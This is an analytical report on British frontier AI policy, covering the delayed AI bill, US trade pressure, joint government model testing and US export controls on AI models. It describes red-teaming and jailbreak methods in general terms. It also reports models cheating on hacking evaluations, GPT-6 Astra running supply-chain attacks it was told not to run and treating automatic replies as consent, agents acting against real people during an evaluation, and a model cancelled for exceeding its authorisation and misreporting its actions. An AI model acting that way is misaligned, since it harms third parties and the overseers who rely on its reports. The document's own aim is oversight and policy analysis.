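Ministers reportedly meant to publish a short bill by Christmas 2024 that would have made developers submit large models to AISI for testing. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would not appear before the summer. Three Labour sources told the paper that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the new Trump administration. That month Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on ethical AI at a summit in Paris, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026).

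In June 2025 ministers postponed the bill again, to the next session of Parliament at the earliest, this time because Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a more comprehensive law that would also deal with copyright. No such law followed, and the government's September 2026 update on its AI policy listed no frontier AI bill. A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's response was due by 14 November, but it had not published one by 17 November.

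At Labour's 2026 conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a new reason for not introducing an AI bill. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers of the law firm CMS says Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a civil lawsuit but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

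Narayan's reason would be weak even if he were right about copyright. Britain uses models that American companies train in America, and British copyright law does little to restrict that training. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The bill Labour first planned would have covered the testing of powerful models, which matters wherever a company trains them.

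In October Narayan sounded more willing to act and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement brought no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. But that month the government also proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, Britain could get much of what the missing AI bill promised without introducing that bill.

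Burnham had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, and at the end of November he warned of the "huge risks" of frontier models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He still relied on voluntary action. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common international safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing dedicated legislation at home.

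Putting international agreement first gives the United States considerable influence over when Britain legislates, even if it doesn't seek that influence. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. If Britain will not legislate until the G20 agrees, an American refusal could delay a British law indefinitely.

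### How much of the delay was Washington's doing?

The Technology Prosperity Deal cannot have caused the early delays. The bill missed its Christmas 2024 target nine months before the two governments signed the deal, and ministers had postponed it again by June 2025. The prospect of a deal might still have contributed. Trump had won the election in November 2024, and a British government hoping to avoid tariffs had reason to be careful.

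More recent reports also point to that caution. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats told Trump officials, days before Burnham took office, that he would not target American technology companies. According to mitk.am, a person familiar with the government's thinking said in September that the government worried that signing formal international agreements on AI could alienate the White House. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico investigation, describes a government caught between American resistance to international regulation and increasingly dark warnings from AI laboratories. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and none of it shows that the United States asked Britain to abandon a domestic bill.

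Domestic politics explains much of the delay without any American involvement. Ministers added copyright to the bill, which tied it to a dispute that British governments have failed to settle since 2022. That year the government proposed letting anyone mine copyrighted text and data for any purpose, then dropped the plan after a backlash from the creative industries. Menon, in *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition*, notes that the EU has meanwhile settled on a working system that lets copyright owners opt out.

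The copyright dispute also suggests that Britain doesn't simply give American AI companies what they want. Ministers were trying to revive the technology deal when they gave up the opt-out plan that OpenAI wanted.

Corporate lobbying is another possible cause. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 AI-related lobbying engagements with ministers in London and with Scottish ministers and legislators in 2022, and an eleven-fold increase by 2025. Some of that growth is to be expected when a technology becomes important. Lobbying is also hard to separate from trade pressure, because the same companies can ask for light rules in London and for diplomatic help in Washington. RUSI noted that companies investing in British AI had lobbied against the Online Safety Act.

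The difference between the tax and the AI bill suggests that American influence was real but limited. The US loudly demanded that Britain drop the tax, and Britain refused. The US made no comparable public demand about the AI bill, yet the bill made no progress. It may have stalled for domestic reasons, or because it was easy to give up, since it raised no money and nobody would notice if it never passed. Both explanations are probably partly true, and I would not trust a precise estimate of how much each contributed.

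The lost law would probably have slowed frontier AI very little. Major developers already let AISI test many of their models voluntarily, so making testing a legal duty would have added few days to most releases. The law would have mattered if a developer refused testing, or if a test found a serious problem and ministers had the power to act on it. Labour's first plan reportedly focused on testing, and it is unclear whether it would have let anyone block a release.

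### The European comparison

The EU already had an AI law when American pressure increased. In July 2025 the Centre for European Reform wrote that Trump appeared to be demanding that Europe drop digital services taxes, abolish its competition law for large platforms, and weaken both its online safety law and the AI Act.

The EU did later postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them by 16 months for some systems, to December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to August 2028. The amendment left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, so the EU kept most of its rules for frontier developers.

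The European Commission gave domestic reasons for the delay. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business. In July 2025, European companies including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral had asked for a pause. American pressure may have contributed, but the EU had no technology deal like Britain's to protect, so governments evidently can postpone AI rules without one.

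### The case for light, shared rules

Supporters of regulatory alignment think it can remove duplicate work without making anyone less safe. If Britain and the United States each require similar tests and separate reports, the second set delays the release, and regulators may learn nothing from it. In a joint statement, techUK (2025) and the American trade association ITI urged the two governments to seek strong technology provisions in their trade deal. In the Centre for European Reform's *What would a UK-US economic deal really look like?*, John Springford suggested that Britain could promise an approach to AI regulation similar to America's, which might be preferable to the complications of a full free trade agreement.

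Differing rules can be expensive for companies. Americans for Tax Reform cites an industry estimate that major American companies spend over $2.2 billion a year complying with EU digital rules. The estimate comes from a lobby group and covers digital rules in general, so it is weak evidence about the cost of frontier testing.

Avoiding duplication is a better argument for coordinating rules than for having none. Britain has no frontier AI law to duplicate, and American federal testing is voluntary. The two governments could avoid repeated tests by agreeing on a strict standard and accepting each other's results. A stronger argument for the British government's position is that a law in one medium-sized market may change little about how American companies train their models. An international agreement would therefore achieve more, if Britain could get one.

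### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would be internal government papers, which do sometimes become public. Files released in November 2026 show that in July 2025 Peter Mandelson, then ambassador to Washington, advised Starmer to praise Trump's domestic legislation and to use the president's visit to Scotland to lobby for the technology deal (Cole, 2026, *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show*). The letter shows how much the UK government wanted the deal. Dated drafts of the AI bill, with each department's objections, would show whether trade officials or the copyright dispute delayed the bill.

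The suspension of the technology deal is weaker evidence. Ministers did not bring the bill back after Washington froze the deal, which suggests that protecting the deal was not their only reason for shelving the bill. But they still hoped to revive the deal and avoid new tariffs, so they still had a reason to please Washington. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by a British research institute, described it as realistic that Britain would make targeted concessions on regulatory cooperation in the renewed talks while keeping its digital tax. Any text agreed in those talks will show whether the concessions included AI testing.

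The new clause in the cyber security bill will be a more direct test of trade pressure, because it covers American developers and the government proposed it during the trade negotiations. If ministers withdraw or narrow it after American complaints, that would be much stronger evidence of such pressure than anything in the history of the AI bill. If they pass and use it, it will be hard to argue that trade terms prevent Britain from regulating frontier AI.

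## Does joint testing by allies make frontier AI safer, and does it delay releases?

Government testers have made some AI products safer by finding weaknesses that the developers then fixed. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an allied test. AISI and CAISI have run few of the published tests together. More often, one worked alone or each examined a different part of the same product.

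### How a government test works

Britain has no law that requires testing. AISI has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. CAISI's arrangements are also voluntary. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes these five as all the major American developers, although Meta is not among them.

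The developer then prepares special access for CAISI. Ordinary users get a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, usually with separate programs called classifiers that scan conversations and block harmful ones. Developers often give CAISI versions with these safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Otherwise, refusals would keep testers from seeing what the model can do.

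The next step depends on what the testers want to measure. In a capability evaluation, they turn off the model's safeguards, give it tasks in hacking, chemistry or biology, and count how many it completes. To test the safeguards themselves, which is called red-teaming, they leave them on and look for jailbreaks, prompts that get the model to do what its developer has forbidden. AISI also runs alignment evaluations to see whether a model disobeys its instructions or sabotages the work it was given.

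No published rule seems to set how long testers get. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 family of models in July 2026. Private testing firms had access from 3 June, 36 days before OpenAI published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). AISI's work on two OpenAI products in 2025 lasted from May to August.

A test that is short or uses little computing power can make a model look weaker than it is. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in simulated networks, it let the model use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The results were still improving at that limit, and AISI expected them to improve further with more tokens. Cheating by the model can also distort a score. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

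Testers share their findings with the developer during the test. The developer reproduces each weakness, changes its safeguards and lets the testers try again. OpenAI staff met AISI staff about once a week in 2025, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with both institutes during critical periods. In the United States, specialists from other government departments can join or comment on evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

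The developer also decides when to stop and whether to release the model. AISI can brief ministers and publish its findings, but it can't block a release.

### Joint tests and parallel tests

In April 2024 the US and UK institutes promised a single joint test of a public model, but they soon did more. In August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST said it would work closely with the UK institute on feedback to the two companies. By the end of the year the institutes had jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

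Claude did far better than other models in biological research, but testers found several ways past its safeguards, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. OpenAI's o1 performed about as well overall as the company's older GPT-4o and posed a similar level of cyber risk.

In 2025 the institutes mostly divided the work on OpenAI's products between them. CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. It had early access to study the design but tried attacking the product only after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that worked about half the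 time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, along with its internal policy and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers.

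OpenAI says AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Testers could still find jailbreaks that worked across many requests, but only with sophisticated methods that would probably have got an ordinary user banned. Some of the earlier weaknesses would have been much harder to find without inside access, so fixing them may have prevented less misuse than one might expect from the number of reports.

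The work with Anthropic was closer to a shared test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says both institutes examined several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment and kept finding weaknesses after it. Most involved disguising a harmful request so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic patched some individually, but after one especially general attack it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

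These accounts of what changed come from the companies, which have an interest in looking responsive. NIST repeats their claims and says CAISI completed the evaluations in partnership with AISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also praises the cooperation. No outsider appears to have checked the fixes. But the companies had little reason to invent the serious flaws they admitted to in products that people were already using.

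In July 2026, the institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China whose files anyone can download. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability, according to AISI. Governments can test such a model without the developer's cooperation, but by then it is too late to improve it before release, so the assessment was mainly useful for judging how far behind a competitor was. In October, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and working with the US government and developers on the latest models, according to The Indian Express.

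### What AISI learned from one test

AISI ran the most informative recent test alone. On 1 December 2026 it published an evaluation of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

AISI spent five months building the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with modern protections such as encrypted internal traffic. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrator control of the research section. Nobody had planted a route for it to find, unlike in AISI's earlier simulations.

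| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) adds that both models carried out original security research on their own, which AISI had never seen before.

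Twelve successes are strong evidence that the model can do the task, but they don't prove that it always will. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs about once in 20 tries. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out any runs the model did not complete.

It is less certain how far the result applies to real companies. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders were watching, and some of the usual Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

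AISI nevertheless calls the results a floor, because the models might do better with a bigger budget or a human guide. That is a reasonable claim about the models' abilities, but an alert security team could still stop an attack that worked in this test. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

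According to the same magazine, the two models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. But AISI's April test of Claude used a small, weakly defended network, so the two results are not directly comparable. AISI also plans to test other companies' models, which would give a fairer comparison.

The British government could use the findings straight away. AISI shared them with the prime minister before his speech on AI that week, and the NCSC told organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the findings came out, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026). OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has tighter safeguards and requires extra vetting for wider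 access.

### What allies gain by cooperating

Models are now beating tests faster than institutes can build new ones. The Zero Energy test took five months to make, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it the first time AISI used it. If several governments share the work of building tests, each can replace its tests more often.

The clearest example of sharing is Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, which it released for free in April 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use it. An institute that adopts Inspect can spend its time on new tasks instead of writing the software that runs and scores them. AISI has since released other tools, including one that helps testers follow a model's work step by step and one that saves computing power by stopping a test once the estimate is stable.

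To get comparable results, the institutes need to agree on token limits, instructions and scoring as well as share software. If AISI lets a model use 100 million tokens and CAISI stops it at 10 million, the same model may pass one test and fail the other. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the lack of standardisation between the two institutes, and that some critics therefore think such tests cannot show whether a model is safe.

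The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tries to solve this problem. Its members include AISI and similar bodies in other countries. In July 2025 they ran a joint exercise on AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. In February 2026 they set out where they agreed on evaluation methods and which questions remained open, and that July they met in Seoul to continue. The network has worked on methods and has not given joint verdicts on whether a developer should release a model. AISI cooperates separately with partners in Australia, Canada, France and Germany.

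Cooperation could also reduce duplicate testing. Scale AI, an American company that develops tests with the US institute, says developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. This would be convenient for developers, but Scale AI has a commercial interest in the idea because it would be selling the test. Some duplication is also useful. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks automatically and hired four private firms to look for more, and AISI still found serious ones. If everyone relied on a single shared test, they would be more likely to miss the same weakness.

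Little evidence exists on staff exchange, because neither government seems to have published how many people have moved or for how long. Staff exchange could still be valuable, since much of what a good tester knows is hard to write down. For example, an experienced tester may get a failed attack to work by changing a few words in its instructions.

### Two unequal institutes

AISI, a directorate of the British science department, has more than 100 technical staff. According to an opinion article in Mint, it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, against $10 million for CAISI. The £240 million is more than three times the annual budget, so it presumably covers several years. At the exchange rate used earlier for the investment pledges, £66 million is about $90 million, or nine times CAISI's budget. The other published estimates put the ratio at six to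 eight.

The money matters mostly for staff and preparation. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 in total at the median price, which either institute could afford. Building the network costs far more because it takes months of work by specialists whom private companies also want to hire.

CAISI is in a stronger position in other respects. The leading developers are mostly American, and the US government can pressure them through export controls and federal contracts, even though CAISI itself has no power over releases. The Commerce Department has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. AISI's access depends partly on the goodwill of Washington as well as the companies, as it found when it lost early access to some new models for 17 days in autumn 2026.

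CAISI's position at home has been less stable than AISI's. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly had to leave as CAISI's director after four days, and early in President Trump's term observers expected CAISI to turn from AI safety to acceleration. CAISI kept testing despite this. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

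AISI has the larger specialist team, while CAISI has access to classified American knowledge and is closer to the companies. Both therefore benefit from a partnership, but Britain would lose more if it ended.

### Has a test ever delayed a release?

Testing delays a release only if it finishes after everything else the developer has to do. The delay can be written as

delay = start of test + testing time + repair time − planned release date

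with all the terms in weeks from the day the model is ready, and a delay of zero if the result is negative. Suppose a developer needs six weeks for its own checks, testing takes four and repairs take one. If the testers start immediately, they finish in week five and cause no delay. If they get the model three weeks late, they finish in week eight and the release slips by two weeks. These figures are invented, but they show why early access matters to developers as well as to testers.

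The public record contains several tests that could have caused a delay:

| Model or product | Who tested it | What the testers found | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Two security flaws | Already released; fixed within a business day |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | AISI and CAISI | Ways past the classifiers | Released; repairs before and after |
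| GPT-5.6, 2026 | AISI | Jailbreaks in every round | Released after repairs |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | AISI | Simulated attacks outside its instructions | Released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | AISI | Broke into Zero Energy | Released before AISI published |

GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that a worrying test result doesn't stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in every round of testing, AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of hacking request. AISI often developed them within hours, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but it released the model even though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

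OpenAI pointed out that AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as it worked, which a real attacker couldn't. The company had also added other barriers, such as account bans and identity checks for the most sensitive uses, and it thought the model would help defenders more than attackers. These are reasonable arguments, but OpenAI itself decided whether they outweighed AISI's findings, and it had a commercial interest in the answer.

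Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off and told it which systems it was allowed to attack. The model still completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It often asked for permission first and sometimes treated an automatic reply as consent. AISI cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. The rate rose across three successive models, so testing did not prevent this behaviour from becoming more common.

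OpenAI cancelled a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI had found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, so its work may have encouraged OpenAI to look for the problem or take it more seriously, though OpenAI has not said so.

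Companies kept releasing frontier models while AISI could not run all its tests. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If the companies needed AISI's highest-risk tests before a release, the pause should have delayed these launches, and there is no sign that it did.

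Some delays may never become public. A developer that spends a week fixing a weakness can say it had always planned to release on the later date, and Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards must have taken some time. OpenAI also says its work with AISI is ongoing and not tied to individual launches, so outsiders could not easily trace a delay to a particular test. Joint testing most likely delays releases by a few days or weeks, and often not at all. Research on the next model would continue in the meantime.

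Joint testing is more likely to restrict what a model will do for some users than to delay its release for long. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as before, and it admits that they also inconvenience some legitimate users. AISI's jailbreaks were presumably one reason for the stricter safeguards, though the company's own testing was another.

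### Can testing speed up deployment?

OpenAI says its work with the two institutes is increasing the adoption of AI. This is plausible, because a bank or hospital can't easily test a model itself and may buy sooner if it knows that government experts have looked for serious flaws. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, wrote that a government "stamp of approval" would help with trust, and that OpenAI would not want its competitors to get one first.

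The public results also give buyers reasons for caution. Raconteur reports that every model AISI tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks, and concludes that firms in finance, healthcare and law must assess the security of AI systems themselves rather than rely on a trusted supplier. A company that follows this advice will deploy more slowly. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy with a warning about attacks, which might persuade some firms to buy AI for defence and others to disconnect systems from the internet.

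Testing could have a larger effect through governments than through buyers. Ministers who know that experts examine most new models may see less need for a law that would make releases harder for every developer. Good safeguards also give a company an argument for publicly releasing a model it would otherwise have offered only to selected customers. Nobody has measured either effect, and there seems to be no study comparing sales or approvals of tested and untested models. OpenAI's claim about adoption is still unproven, and the company benefits from it.

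### Approval without control

Critics object that voluntary testing lets developers say the government has examined their models even if they ignore the results. Raconteur points out that AISI's findings are not binding. Schwartz worries that OpenAI could use its closeness to the testers, together with lobbying, to shape the rules in its own favour. Testers who depend on developers' goodwill may also avoid publishing anything that might jeopardise their access to the next model.

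The usual reply is that without the agreements there would, at least for now, be less testing, not stricter testing. Governments would learn about new abilities only when everyone else did, and the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent might have gone unfixed until a criminal found them. AISI has also been willing to embarrass the companies it depends on. It published the results on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, and the GPT-5.6 system card records AISI's view that more jailbreaks would follow.

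This reply is a convincing defence of testing but a weaker defence of keeping it voluntary. The same experts could do the same tests under a law that required access and let someone postpone a release. Under such a law, a developer might share only the minimum and argue with regulators over every result, whereas Anthropic gave testers live classifier scores and details of its safeguards because it wanted their help. But aviation and medicine show that legally required access and willing cooperation can coexist.

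Whether advice from joint testing is enough depends largely on how dangerous the next models are. Advice is often enough when the worst findings are weaknesses that a developer can fix in a day or a month, because the company usually wants to fix them too. It is not enough when fixing the problem would mean giving up a profitable launch. OpenAI gave up such a launch with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it made that decision itself, and no allied government could have required it.

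## What happens when one ally controls access to the models?

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it, and nearly all the leading developers must obey American law. The United States used this leverage at least twice in 2026. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two new models. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. These restrictions delayed some deployment, mostly abroad, but there is little sign that they slowed development.

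### The June export order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would consult the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the government could get access up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasises that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require developers to get a licence or clearance.

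Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement anyway, under older export law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders in the Project Glasswing programme. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

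Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Business Standard's report that the US had blocked Anthropic's latest models from foreign nationals evidently refers to the same episode.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond badly to a minor flaw.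 But if Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger.

### Was the order legal?

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, the export-control agency, confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered nearly all foreigners, including British and Japanese citizens. He also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

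It is harder to say whether using an AI model legally counts as exporting it. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. BIS has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

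The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the US as an export. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later and no ruling seems to have settled the question.

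Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments would therefore have had no formal opportunity to raise an ally's objections.

### What allied users lost

The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so an office worker in London or Seoul could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and lose little. Companies that had built Fable into their software had a bigger problem, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them to look for every internal tool and automated agent that might send requests to the model.

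Foreign cyber defenders probably lost the most. On 26 June, Lutnick let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The organisations that regained access then were American. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners. A brief update the next day announced that access to both models was restored, but it didn't mention those partners.

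Axios reported that the loss of access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report, says the European Commission warned that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. It also says Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect the country.

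### What happened in September and October

The June order was official and became public within hours. Much less is on the record about the autumn dispute, and the most important claims about it come from anonymous officials.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access | Letter from AISI's director |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after AISI has tested it | Letter from AISI's director; Cabinet Office |
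| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The companies |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Two unnamed sources, then an unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has restored access | Newspaper report |
| 12 October | Britain says AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | AI minister, by name |

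Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model when it came out. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give access to more domestic and international partners, but did not say whether the government had asked for the restriction.

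On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request is very likely real, since an official from each government and a third source support the report, but neither government has published it.

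It is much less clear which models the request covered. ITPro linked it to the models launched on 22 September, but nobody has published a list. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American official describing review as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, the policy should also have covered GPT-6 Astra, which AISI did test before release. American reviewers may have finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI time to test it, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

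The link to Mythos 5.1 is also uncertain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict the model. Some British officials suspected this in early September, but the Financial Times could not confirm it. Politico's article gives only the date the request was disclosed, so the request may have come before the launch.

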